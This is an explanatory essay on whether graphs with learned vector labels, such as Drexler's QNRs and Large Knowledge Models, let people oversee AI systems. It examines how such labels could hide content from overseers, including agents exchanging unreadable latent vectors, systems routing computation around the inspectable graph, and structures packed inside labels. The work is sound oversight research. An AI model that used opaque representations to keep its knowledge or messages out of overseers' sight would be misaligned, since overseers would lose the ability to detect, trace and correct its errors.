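# Whether graphs with learned vector labels help people oversee AI systems

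## What a graph with vector labels is, and what oversight asks of it

A graph, in the mathematical sense, consists of points (nodes) and connections between some of them (edges). Engineers have stored knowledge in graphs for decades, labeling each node and edge with a word or a name. Neural networks, the technology behind current AI, store knowledge as very long lists of numbers that are set during training and that no one reads directly. Some researchers want to combine the two by labeling a graph's nodes and edges with learned lists of numbers (vectors) instead of words. K. Eric Drexler described the best-known version in 2021 at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expects AI systems to record and exchange knowledge in this form, and he argues that people could inspect it more easily than an ordinary network. That matters for safety because someone has to notice,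 early enough to act, when an AI system has stored something false or dangerous.

### Words on a graph

*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines a directed edge-labelled graph as a set of nodes and a set of labelled edges that run from one node to another. The direction matters because a statement such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile" makes no sense in reverse. The graph structure is what remains without the labels, namely which nodes exist, which of them have an edge between them, and which way each edge points.

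A knowledge graph is such a graph whose nodes represent entities of interest and whose edges represent relations between them, although Hogan and colleagues concede that the definition remains contentious. The practitioners interviewed for *Knowledge Graphs in Practice* (2023) added that a knowledge graph should help humans as well as machines to understand what the data "actually means". Word labels help readers do this. Even an ordinary knowledge graph contains some nodes labelled only with an internal code, such as the EID15 and EID16 that Hogan and colleagues give to events in their example about tourism in Chile. A reader can still follow EID15's edges to a name, a type and a venue, all in words.

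### Numbers on a graph

A vector label, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a system learns in training and attaches to a node or an edge. One number from the list usually tells a person nothing. The meaning lies in where the whole list sits relative to other lists, if one treats each as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

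$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Drexler's *LLMs and Beyond* (2025) gives 4,096 numbers as a typical vector length. The cosine similarity between two random vectors of that length averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so even a similarity of 0.05 probably reflects something the system has learned. Drexler estimates that the space holds more than 10²⁰ vectors of which no two have a cosine similarity above 0.15, far more than the number of words in any dictionary.

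A vector label is opaque when the overseer has no trusted translation for it. Opacity therefore depends on the overseer as well as the label. The system may use the label without difficulty, and a good enough decoder (any method that produces a readable description from a vector) would make it readable.

In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) calls his version "quasilinguistic neural representations", or QNRs. A QNR is a graph with vector labels, used in place of sentences. Vectors replace words, and the graph replaces syntax. He considers both replacements strictly more expressive than the originals. A vector can designate any word and also things that words describe badly, such as an image, while a directed graph can represent the syntax of a sentence and other structures too. The abstract of his full report, *QNRs* (2021), gives another reason to replace words with vectors.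 Vocabularies are "nondifferentiable", which means that training can't improve a word by adjusting it slightly, as it can a vector.

The definition has no clear boundary. Drexler sees no sharp distinction between QNRs and combinations of vectors and graphs already in use. A commenter on his later post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, asked for a brief mathematical definition because they could not see how Drexler had defined a syntax over embeddings that generalises formal logic and natural language.

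Half of the answer existed already. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, write a graph as

$$G=(u,V,E),\qquad V=\{v_i\},\qquad E=\{(e_k,r_k,s_k)\}$$

Here *u* is an attribute of the whole graph, each *vᵢ* is the attribute of a node, and each edge has an attribute *eₖ*, a receiver *rₖ* and a sender *sₖ*. In a QNR the attributes are vector labels. An overseer who can't translate any of them can read only the senders and receivers. The formula leaves out the "quasilinguistic" half, which requires the graph to express assertions as a sentence does. That half is harder to define because it depends on what the labels come to represent during training.

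Drexler's proposal in *Large Knowledge Models* (2025) relies less on the graph. It describes an external, persistent store that holds knowledge as bundles of vectors. Each bundle is a separate data object that can have its sources attached. Bundles can refer to other bundles, and the nodes of a conventional graph database can point to them, so there are still explicit connections to follow.

An ordinary neural network offers its overseers much less. In a fully connected layer, the most common building block, every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, and Battaglia and colleagues note that this design does not isolate information. One could draw the layer as a graph, but it would have every possible edge, so the edges alone wouldn't show which fact bears on which. Drexler describes the knowledge in conventional language models as sitting in "opaque, indivisible blocks"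 of parameters. "Indivisible" is a little strong, since he also mentions sparse autoencoders, which resolve one internal vector into dozens of weighted components. An unstructured vector state is better understood as one whose parts and connections aren't already marked, though researchers may still find some of them.

### Six nodes

Suppose a medical AI system recommends a drug based on a small piece of stored knowledge with six nodes and six edges. The table shows each label in words, then as an overseer would find it in a graph with vector labels. The numbers are invented, and a real label would have thousands of them.

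| Part of the graph | Label in words | Label in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| D | the drug | (0.12, −0.87, 0.40, …) |
| P | blood pressure | (−0.55, 0.08, 0.31, …) |
| C | the claim "D lowers P" | (0.67, 0.21, −0.09, …) |
| T | a clinical trial | (−0.14, 0.73, 0.52, …) |
| M | the manufacturer | (0.38, −0.46, −0.71, …) |
| R | the recommendation | (0.05, 0.59, −0.33, …) |
| M→T | funds | (−0.62, −0.17, 0.28, …) |
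| M→D | makes | (0.44, 0.36, 0.81, …) |
| T→C | reports | (−0.29, 0.90, −0.11, …) |
| C→D | subject | (0.73, −0.02, 0.19, …) |
| C→P | object | (0.70, −0.25, 0.16, …) |
| R→C | relies on | (−0.08, 0.47, 0.65, …) |

The claim has its own node so that other nodes can be connected to it. Hogan and colleagues use flights as an example. An airline can't be attached to an edge labelled "flight" from Santiago to Arica, so they make the flight a node and connect it to both cities and to the companies that offer it. Likewise, if the claim were a single edge labelled "lowers" from D to P, the trial couldn't be connected to it.

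With the labels written in words, anyone can see that the recommendation relies on the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure, that a trial reports this claim, and that the drug's maker paid for the trial.

With the middle column covered, the overseer can still see that R rests on one claim, that this claim has one source, and that M has links to both the source and the drug. That is enough to make a careful reviewer uneasy without translating any vectors.

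The overseer can no longer see whether the drug lowers blood pressure or raises it, because only the numbers attached to C would differ. A graph with "raises" in that place has the same six nodes and six arrows. The overseer also can't tell whether M funds the trial or is suing the people who ran it. These two readings raise opposite suspicions, since a company that paid for a trial probably wanted a favourable result, while one that sues over it probably didn't get one.

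Even the part that survives requires some knowledge from outside the graph. With bare arrows, T and R look much alike, since each has a single outgoing edge, which leads to C. M points at T and nothing points at R, but this doesn't settle which of them supports the claim and which depends on it. To say "R rests on one claim, which has one source", the overseer must already know that R is a recommendation, C a claim and T a source. A real system would probably provide that information, because R is output as advice to a doctor, and a store built like a Large Knowledge Model would link its content to source documents. An anchor is a node or edge whose meaning people know independently in this way. The example with opaque labels assumes anchors for the kinds of thing involved, but not for what C asserts or how M is connected to T.

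### What overseers have to do

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate": understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, override or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe halt. An annotated copy of *Article 14* gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

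The Article refers to a system's operation and output. It does not expressly require that anyone be able to read what the system has stored, so a store of opaque labels would not break the rule as written. Whether people could do what the Article requires of them with such a store is a separate question.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. In their account, overseers repeatedly monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. Monitoring succeeds only if cues to a problem are available and the overseer both detects them and interprets them correctly. In the six-node graph, the lone source is an available cue. A reversed claim is also a cue, but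 it is in the label on C, and the overseer can't learn anything by looking at that label.

An overseer who knows that something is wrong also needs to know what to do about it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. The last two concern the person, so changing how the system stores knowledge will do little for them. On their account, epistemic access includes knowing what effects an intervention would have, and causal power excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A graph could easily become a pseudo-option. If the medical system has also stored the claim about D in its ordinary parameters, deleting C may not change the recommendation.

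From these accounts one can draw four tasks, and together they make up human oversight in the sense that matters here.

- **Detecting** means noticing that stored content is wrong or harmful, for instance that C has the effect of the drug backwards.
- **Tracing** means following a bad recommendation to its cause. Did the trial report a false result, or did the system misread a sound one? Gaube and colleagues list records that support tracing among the aids to interpretation.
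- **Predicting** means saying in advance how the system will behave, including how it will behave after a change. If T turns out to be fraudulent and somebody removes it, does R disappear?
- **Correcting** means making the change and having it take effect. Deleting C takes no knowledge of its label. Putting a true claim in its place takes a way of writing the right vector.

"Tracing" has another meaning in the philosophical literature. Following earlier work on meaningful human control, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean finding a person who understood the system and was in a position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

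AI agents are systems that carry out long chains of actions by themselves. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing each action as it happens would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Much of the overseer's work therefore moves to before the agent acts, when people set its rules, and afterwards, when they go through logs and justifications and revise those rules. A persistent graph fits the later stage best, because an investigator with a day can follow R to C and C to T, whereas someone watching dozens of decisions an hour probably can't, whatever the labels look like.

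### Compared with what?

Whether a graph with opaque labels helps people with these four tasks depends on what they would have without it, and there are two sensible assumptions about that.

One comparison is with an unstructured vector state. The medical system holds everything about D, P, T and M in its parameters and produces the recommendation. The overseer has no list of parts and no arrows, and would need to run experiments on the network to learn that the advice depends on a single trial. Neither this system nor the graph has readable labels, so the comparison measures how much visible connections help. They help only if the system uses them and they are sparse enough to rule out some dependencies. A graph that linked every node in the store to every other would be no more informative than the fully connected layer.

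The other answer is the same knowledge in plain words, either as a graph with word labels or as ordinary text. The word-labelled graph has exactly the same arrows, so they give the vector version no advantage, and the comparison measures what people lose when vectors replace the words. Ordinary text has the words but not the arrows, so each version may help in a different way. A paragraph would state outright that the drug lowers blood pressure, but in a long document the overseer may have to work to discover that every mention of the effect goes back to one trial.

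Plain words are a realistic alternative to vector labels, because many AI systems already look up passages of text before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Drexler offers Large Knowledge Models as an improvement on this method, and calls chunks of text a crude way to represent knowledge compared with learned vectors. He may be right that vectors work better for the AI system, but an overseer can read chunks of text. If vectors replace the text, the overseer has only the vectors and any links back to the original sources.

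Both comparisons should also test whether overseers detect, trace, predict and correct better than before, not just how much they can see. Gaube and colleagues point to evidence that transparency and explanations do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention. Installing a graph with opaque labels might well help a hospital whose system now answers from its parameters alone, but it could leave overseers worse off at a hospital whose system now quotes the passages it relies on.

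## The argument that such graphs can be inspected

Drexler makes his case for inspection in section 3.1 of *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*. He wants people to be able to understand an AI system's knowledge through more than its inputs and outputs. He concedes that QNRs "could be opaque" too, but he expects their form to favour small units, each with its own meaning, that combine into larger units through distinct relationships. Such a tendency is called an inductive bias, which means that a design makes some kinds of solution easier to learn than others. Engineers might strengthen this bias through training.

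In his 2021 prospectus, Drexler suggests that graphs could be easier to inspect than text because the meaning of each part would depend less on distant parts. He expects this to follow from explicit references and from labels rich enough to stand without much context. For example, someone reading "The company makes a new drug. It lowers blood pressure." has to look back to find out what "it" is. In a graph, the claim about blood pressure has an edge to the node for the drug. The argument seems right for pronouns but is less clear for labels, because the format doesn't prevent training from packing several claims into one vector or spreading one claim across several. Section 3.1 reports no experiment on which of these happens.

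### How readable the labels might be

Drexler expects readability to vary with the application, and he sketches three cases.

In the easiest case, labels closely match the meanings of natural-language expressions, so people can read the graph by translating it into words, with some loss. In the medical example, the label on C would translate to something like "D lowers P". He suggests that engineers could encourage this by training the system on tasks that begin and end in text, such as translating between languages or reproducing an input sentence. Such training rewards correct output text but doesn't directly reward labels that make sense alone, so a system could succeed at these tasks with the meaning of "lowers" spread over C and both of its edges.

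In a harder case, people can explain what a label is about at least in outline, perhaps with a diagram or a demonstration. Elsewhere in the post, Drexler shows a grid of faces, each a point in a learned space. The difference between two neighbouring faces would be hard to describe in words, but anyone can look at the pictures. Similarly, the label on T might hold a whole curve of blood pressure against dose, which an overseer could plot.

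In what he calls the worst plausible case, people can recognise only the topic of part of the graph. They can tell that it concerns stars and not molecules, or humans and not trees, but its content stays largely opaque. For C, the overseer would learn that the topic is blood pressure, but not the direction of the drug's effect.

A footnote extends this minimum to systems that divide up the world very differently from people. Drexler thinks topics should still be distinguishable "at some level of semantic granularity", but he doesn't say which level, so the claim is easy to satisfy. If "medicine" is the most specific topic an overseer can make out, the claim holds, but the overseer has learned almost nothing about C. He also treats labels with no recognisable topic as implausible, without arguing why.

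As a fallback, he argues that methods that give people some understanding of an ordinary network will probably give them more when applied to a QNR-based system. This is reasonable if the graph has already separated the parts that a researcher would otherwise have to find. Most of his claims are also comparative. In the abstract of *QNRs*, for example, he promises systems "more capable, interpretable, and epistemically reliable" than today's opaque models, but a system could be all of that and still be too hard to oversee.

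The argument for using vectors also weakens the argument that people can read them. In *Large Knowledge Models*, Drexler argues that combining ideas and writing them out again as text degrades their meaning, and that vectors can represent nuance, analogy and uncertainty in ways that natural language can't. If he is right, an overseer who reads a vector translated into text will miss some of its meaning.

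### Large Knowledge Models

Drexler's 2025 proposal depends less on readable labels. *LLMs and Beyond* promises four gains from storing knowledge in external bundles of vectors:

- explicit provenance, because each bundle can have links to its sources and to what the system knows about those sources
- incremental update, because engineers can add new information without affecting the old
- refinement, in which the system filters out errors and combines compatible information
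- cumulative reasoning, because the system keeps its intermediate results and people can trace them

Provenance, incremental updates and traceable reasoning depend mainly on connections and on the bundles being separate, and none of them requires anyone to read a vector. An overseer who wants to know where C came from can follow a link to the trial report, which is written in English. An engineer can add a bundle for a new trial without retraining anything. An investigator can trace a conclusion back through the steps that led to it.

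But the link doesn't guarantee that a bundle matches its source. If the report states that the drug lowers blood pressure and the bundle represents it as raising blood pressure, the link still leads to a sound report, which may reassure the overseer.

Refinement depends on content, since the system has to compare the claims in different bundles. It also makes provenance harder to use. Suppose each refined bundle draws on ten others. After three rounds, one bundle may derive from 1,000 originals while matching none of them exactly. All the links remain, but an overseer can't check the bundle by reading one report.

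The proposed store would also find bundles by similarity search, which returns those whose vectors are nearest to the query's. Engineers could log which bundles the system fetched, but they couldn't tell from the log alone whether the system had missed one that contradicts the rest. They would have to examine the vectors to find out why it was missed.

### Small pieces and one large matrix

Peter McCluskey's *QNR prospects* (2022), a review of Drexler's full report, gives a different reason for optimism. McCluskey writes that the enormous matrices in a model such as GPT-3 mix the digits of pi with philosophical ideas. He expects the difficulty of finding a particular belief in such a matrix to rise roughly in proportion to the amount of knowledge it stores. QNRs would keep knowledge in many small to medium-sized matrices, and he guesses that the difficulty of understanding any one concept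 would rise at most logarithmically with the number of concepts.

The difference would be large. If a store grows from a million concepts to a billion, a difficulty that rises in proportion becomes 1,000 times greater. One that rises with the logarithm becomes only

$$\frac{\log 10^9}{\log 10^6}=\frac{9}{6}=1.5$$

times greater. McCluskey puts a question mark after his estimate, and he warns that the review pushes the limits of his understanding and probably contains several times his usual number of mistakes.

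The estimate also compares finding a belief in a large matrix with understanding a concept that someone has already found, which are different tasks. Separate pieces should make a belief easier to find, provided an overseer can turn a question into a vector and search for its neighbours. That search might lead to C, but it wouldn't show which claim about the drug C represents.

Another reason McCluskey expects readable pieces is that he pictures a more readable system. He describes QNRs as structures that combine natural-language words with neural representations of what the words mean. Some concepts would be anchored to words, and training would make the others slightly more likely to match something people have a name for. His optimism therefore applies only partly to a graph in which every label is opaque.

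McCluskey is also less confident than Drexler about adding knowledge piece by piece. He had hoped that Wikipedia's contributors could build a shared store this way, but after some searching he concluded that adding concepts incrementally would probably lower the quality. Drexler's later promise of incremental updates assumes this problem can be solved. McCluskey still likes the proposal overall. In a comment on Drexler's post, he reaffirmed his review and wrote that QNRs seem likely to "guide AI toward more comprehensible systems", with the possible drawback of speeding up AI progress a little.

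### Five premises

Drexler doesn't set out his argument step by step. One can reconstruct it from five premises:

1. The system really computes its conclusions from the graph.
2. Each node or edge stands for one distinct unit of meaning.
3. People can follow the connections at the sizes in use.
4. What the connections show bears on a task of oversight.
5. People can know the topic of a region without a full translation.

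Drexler himself gives reasons to doubt that a system would always compute its conclusions from the graph. He notes in a footnote to his post that a system can rely on a store without constantly consulting it, because a neural network can absorb the content in training and use it for common operations. In a reply to a commenter, he also sees continuing value in opaque networks for agents that must act skilfully or converse fluently. An investigator might then follow R to C to T and find nothing wrong, even though the advice came from the parameters. The commenter expected this kind of failure to be typical, arguing that a capable learner will put whatever doesn't fit the graph into the unconstrained parts of the system.

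The premise about distinct units matters because an arrow leads to a whole node. If C also encodes that the drug causes fainting, an arrow from R to C doesn't show which of the two facts the recommendation is based on. The units must also keep the same meaning over time. Another commenter noticed that neither the post nor the prospectus mentions drift, the gradual change in what a representation stands for. Storing the numbers permanently wouldn't prevent drift, since the same numbers might stand for something different in a retrained model. Even a unit with a distinct meaning may not be readable, because C could stand for a precise idea that no human has a word for.

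Drexler expects vector databases to hold billions of items, but a person can investigate one recommendation without reading them all. The relevant part might be six nodes, or it might be more than a thousand, as with the refined bundle that rests on three rounds of merging. With that many nodes, the person would need software to select what to look at.

Whether the connections are relevant depends on the task. C's lone source is a useful warning about the recommendation only if the edges are reasonably complete. In another footnote, Drexler notes that a system may be able to compute some connections from the vectors themselves, and that the explicit graph is to that extent a "performance optimization". The medical system might therefore connect C with a second trial because their labels are similar, without any edge between them, and an overseer who counted edges would get the number of sources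 wrong.

*HyLaT* (2026) offers some evidence that people could recognise topics in the vectors. It describes AI agents that communicate through a mixture of text and vectors, and it plots the final vectors they produced on five datasets along their main directions of variation. Vectors from the same subject domain clustered together, although the model had never received domain labels. The paper concludes that the vectors reflect meaning rather than surface form. However, the datasets may also differ in how they phrase their questions, which could produce the same clusters.

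This evidence also gives little support for using the graph, because the clusters appeared in the agents' messages, without a knowledge graph. If ordinary vectors already cluster by topic, an overseer can recognise topics in an unstructured system too. The graph may help show where one topic ends and another begins, but topic recognition is a weak reason to prefer it.

### Better than nothing, or good enough

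These premises might imply the weak conclusion that a graph with opaque labels is easier to oversee than an unstructured vector state. They might also imply the stronger conclusion that people can oversee a system well enough by inspecting such a graph.

The weak conclusion requires a system that uses the graph, people who can follow the relevant part of it, and connections that bear on at least one task (premises 1, 3 and 4). It requires distinct units only in a loose sense. Each node must be small enough that an arrow to it rules something out, so a node that contained all of pharmacology would be useless. Topic recognition helps but isn't necessary. If these conditions hold, and R and T have anchors, an investigator can trace R to C and T and predict that a fraudulent trial would undermine the recommendation, even if nobody translates C.

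A graph that the system doesn't use could even do harm, because an overseer who trusts it may check less carefully than one who knows there is nothing to inspect.

The strong conclusion needs all five premises, and even then it doesn't follow when the overseer's job includes catching false content. Suppose all five hold for the medical system, so the recommendation depends on C, C is a single claim, the path is short, the only source is relevant, and everyone can see that the topic is blood pressure. The overseer still can't tell whether the system has the drug's effect backwards. To check that, the overseer needs a sixth premise to hold, that people have a translation of the important labels that matches the content the system actually uses.

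That premise would largely hold if labels track natural language, as in one of Drexler's cases. In his case where people can explain the content in outline, it might hold for some labels, if the outline includes the detail in question. In his worst plausible case, people can tell only what topic a label concerns, which isn't enough to establish the premise.

Some overseers can do their job without translating any claims. An auditor might only have to check that every recommendation has two sources with no upstream node in common, and could do that with reliable anchors for recommendations and sources and a complete set of edges. Whether opaque labels are good enough therefore depends on the overseer's duties, and a hospital would presumably want its overseers to check more than sources.

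### Systems that come close

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 resemble part of Drexler's proposal.

Some AI agents now send each other vectors over a network that their engineers can see. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, surveys eighteen such methods. Depending on the method, agents exchange word-level embeddings, hidden states (vectors from inside the network) or key-value caches (the record that a model keeps of text it has already processed). Interlat, the system in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), passes on hidden states from the sender's last layer. The receiver inserts them among the vectors for its ordinary text:

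$$E=[e(x_1),\dots,e(x_i),\,h_1,\dots,h_L,\,e(x_j)]$$

Here each *e(x)* represents a piece of text, *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ mark the beginning and end of the message, and *h*₁ to *h*_L are the sender's hidden states. A small trained adapter rescales the hidden states before they reach the receiver.

An engineer could log which agent wrote to which and how many vectors it sent. That log would be a graph with opaque labels on its edges, but its nodes would be agents, not drugs or claims. An arrow from a research agent to a planning agent shows that something passed between them, but little about what the recommendation depends on. It is also weak evidence that the planning agent used what it received. *HyLaT* reports that agents writing their second-round vectors attended mostly to the other agent's first-round vectors, but cautions that such attention patterns are not causal explanations.

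These messages are also far from a shared language. Twelve of the methods that Liu compares assume that the sender and receiver are the same model. Between different models, vectors of the same length may encode incompatible features. The BIGMAS system is closer to Drexler's common store, since its agents leave structured latent messages in a shared workspace. But an orchestrator passes the workspace's state to the agents, and Liu doesn't describe a graph of claims and sources.

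Liu prefers text where people need to review what agents communicate, even if the network itself is visible. Where auditability is a strict requirement, Liu suggests a hybrid in which the protocol sends a short readable statement with the vectors and binds the two together. Cryptography can establish that nobody altered the vectors on the way, but not that the statement describes them correctly. Liu also warns that a legitimate sender may still transmit something harmful.

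AI agents' memory stores are the other close match. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes graph memories in which a node's attributes typically include text or a vector, so a store containing only vectors would fit its description. Many existing stores, however, use vectors as search keys and keep the content as text. According to *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), G-Memory computes vectors for current and past queries, AriGraph computes them for short factual statements, and both use cosine similarity to find relevant entries.

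REALM, a system described in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026), has the connections that Drexler wants and uses labels that people can read. Its nodes are entities, events, episodes or facts, and its edges are logical, causal, hierarchical or associative. Each node contains its source content, a description and keywords or names. But REALM reorganises the connections after using them, so someone investigating a bad recommendation a week later may find a different graph from the one that produced it, unless somebody kept a copy.

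Other designs use vectors without a graph. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) defines latent memory as memory that a model carries in its internal representations instead of readable text, and lists the lack of plaintext as one of latent memory's advantages. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) gives MemoryLLM and M+ as examples. Both reserve a fixed set of vectors at each layer of a language model.

| System | Visible connections | What the vectors do | What people can read directly |
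|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat | Between agents | Carry the message | Who wrote to whom |
| *HyLaT* | Between agents | Carry part of the message | Who wrote to whom, and the text part |
| G-Memory, AriGraph | Between stored entries | Help to find entries | The stored text |
| REALM | Between entities, events, episodes and facts | Not part of the node format | Sources, descriptions and types of connection |
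| MemoryLLM, M+ | No explicit graph of claims | Hold the memory itself | None of the stored content |

G-Memory and AriGraph are awkward precedents for Drexler because they allow search by meaning while keeping the text. A designer who wanted to remove the text would have to show that the vectors hold something useful that words can't express. That extra content would probably be the hardest part for an overseer to translate.

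## How much of the content sits in the labels

In the drug example, node C held exactly one claim, and the recommendation was based on it. These are two of the five premises behind Drexler's argument, and a graph format guarantees neither. Training determines what goes into each label and how much the system relies on it. If a label has room for far more than one claim, and training encourages the system to fill it, an overseer who can read only the arrows will miss most of the information the system holds.

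### Conservation of computation

The commenter who expected capable learners to work around the graph called the problem "conservation of computation". The argument is that an unconstrained system would probably represent the world in a loosely hierarchical way, with parts connected by complicated functions that also change the system's own state, and no simple graph would capture this. If engineers restrict the system to a simple graph of pieces that people understand, and it still performs just as well, the complicated processing is presumably still happening in whatever part they left unconstrained. Better training makes this worse, because a more powerful search is better at finding somewhere to put the complicated processing.

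The commenter still thought QNRs could give people a rough picture of what an AI system knows, but didn't expect detailed guarantees.

Equal performance is a reason to suspect this but doesn't prove it, because two systems can get the same results by different methods, and the constrained system may use one that suits the graph. The argument also doesn't apply to a constrained system that performs worse, since that system may really have lost the part that people couldn't read.

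In a reply collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler wrote that the distribution of computation, learning and capacity affects where a system keeps its knowledge, though he said he didn't understand the phrase "conservation of computation". He expects many agents to share one large store of knowledge, and rejects the idea of a single agent that learns everything. Each agent would have enough resources for its own task, but not orders of magnitude more, and would pass difficult problems to AI services in the cloud.

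This answers part of the objection. A small agent can't keep a private copy of a store that holds most of what people and machines know, so it has to look things up. Drexler also finds it implausible that a network with a trillion parameters is the best place to store a detail like the 824th digit of pi. But he expects heavily used skills and common sense to stay in the networks, and these probably affect far more decisions than such details do. The cloud services that handle the hardest problems would also presumably be large.

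Drexler's reply also doesn't address the labels. Limiting the agents would push knowledge into the store, as he wants, but the vector labels take up most of the space there.

### Counting the bits

Consider a directed graph with 50 numbered nodes and 80 edges, in which no node is connected to itself and no edge appears twice. An edge could go in any of 50 × 49 = 2,450 places. Recording which 80 of them the graph uses takes

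$$\log_2\binom{2450}{80}\approx 504\ \text{bits}$$

Now give each node a label of 1,024 numbers, stored at 16 bits each. The labels take up

$$50\times 1024\times 16=819{,}200\ \text{bits}$$

so the connections are about 0.06% of the size of the labels. If the 80 edges have labels of the same length, the figure falls to about 0.02%.

Even 504 bits is a generous count for the connections, because it assumes that the overseer knows which node is which, and an overseer with no anchors doesn't. There are 50! ways to number the nodes, and specifying one takes 214 bits, so the pattern of arrows alone may hold as few as 290 bits.

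A label takes up 819,200 bits of storage, but a working system would use much less of that capacity. The system has to tolerate small errors in the numbers, so many neighbouring vectors must count as the same label. Drexler estimates that there are 10²⁰ nearly unrelated vectors. If each stood for one concept and a label could pick out only one of them, the label would hold about 66 bits. That figure is probably too low, since one vector can combine several concepts.

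The table shows how the balance shifts with the kind of label. The connections take 504 bits in every row.

| Label on each node | Bits per label | Bits in 50 labels | Connections as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 symbols | 6.6 | 332 | 60% |
| One word from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 15.6 | 780 | 39% |
| One of 10²⁰ distinct vectors | 66 | 3,322 | 13% |
| 1,024 numbers at 1 bit each | 1,024 | 51,200 | 1% |
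| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 | 819,200 | 0.06% |

Words also carry more content than the connections between them, so it isn't unusual for a graph's labels to hold most of its content. But people can read both the words and the connections.

The number of bits also doesn't measure importance. The six arrows in the drug example take about 19 bits, and they were enough to make a reviewer suspicious of the manufacturer. Whether the drug raises or lowers blood pressure is recorded in a label and takes only one bit, but a mistake there could kill someone.

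Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a language model can recover from one vector, in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They kept the model's parameters fixed and adjusted a single input vector until the model reproduced a given text almost exactly. The longest text had 1,568 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is perhaps 1,200 words of English. The limit depended on how hard the text was for the model to predict, so some of the recovered content came from the model's own knowledge of English.

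Earlier methods that used a trained encoder typically stored no more than about ten tokens per vector. Storing more required optimising a separate vector for each text, so ordinary training may leave most of a label's capacity unused. But ten tokens is enough for two claims, as in "lowers blood pressure but causes fainting".

### A graph inside a label

A label can also have internal structure. Adding vectors isn't enough to represent that structure, because addition ignores order. If the vector for the manufacturer is (2, 1) and the vector for the trial team is (0, 3), their sum is (2, 4) whether the manufacturer is suing the trial team or the trial team is suing the manufacturer.

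Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, proposed a solution in 1990 called the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers (the things in it), each paired with a role (its position). Each filler and each role has a vector. The tensor product of the two is a table that contains every number in one vector multiplied by every number in the other, and the representation is the sum of these tables:

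$$T=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i$$

If the role of suing is (1, 0) and the role of being sued is (0, 1), the two lawsuits now look different:

$$\text{manufacturer sues: }\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{trial team sues: }\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column shows who is suing and the second shows who is being sued. More generally, Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe how to recover a filler by "unbinding". One multiplies *T* by a vector *uⱼ* chosen so that its product with role *j* is 1 and its product with every other role is 0:

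$$T\,u_j=\sum_i f_i\,(r_i\cdot u_j)=f_j$$

Such vectors always exist if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others.

A label of 1,024 numbers can store a 32 × 32 table, so it could hold 32 fillers in 32 independent roles, all of them exactly recoverable in principle. It could also hold every edge of a second graph with 32 nodes. If these hidden nodes have linearly independent vectors of length 32, each edge can be represented as the tensor product of its source and target vectors, and the sum of these products records all the edges. The overseer would see only the one visible node that carries the label.

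The numbers wouldn't look like a graph, either. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a version in which a further linear transformation stretches, rotates and shifts the table. In their example, which uses pairs of letters, the simplest encoding of CA is (3, 1), because C and A are the third and first letters of the alphabet. After the transformation the numbers look arbitrary, but another neural network can easily undo the transformation.

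Ordinary networks seem to learn this kind of structure without anyone building it in. McCoy and colleagues trained networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. For each network, they trained a second model, which could produce only tensor product representations, to imitate the network's internal vectors. They then fed the imitations to the output half of the original network and counted how often it still produced the whole list correctly.

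When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the average score was above 0.99 for eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task and 0.973 for the other. When every letter had the same role, so that order was lost, the imitations were poor. A scheme with 729 roles did worse than the one based on both ends, which had 21, so extra flexibility doesn't explain the success.

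McCoy and colleagues report similar structure in seven large language models and were able to edit it. In the structure for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective, and the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The edit is better evidence than a good imitation alone because it shows that the model's behaviour depends on the structure.

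An overseer who wanted to use this method on C would first have to guess the roles. McCoy and colleagues supplied them by hand, and a reasonable guess can fail. Roles that counted positions from the right imitated one kind of list-reversing network nearly perfectly, but roles that counted from the left imitated it poorly. They mention earlier work that learned the roles automatically, but they chose tasks where people could form clear hypotheses about the roles. Nobody has a clear hypothesis about the inside of a label that a machine learned.

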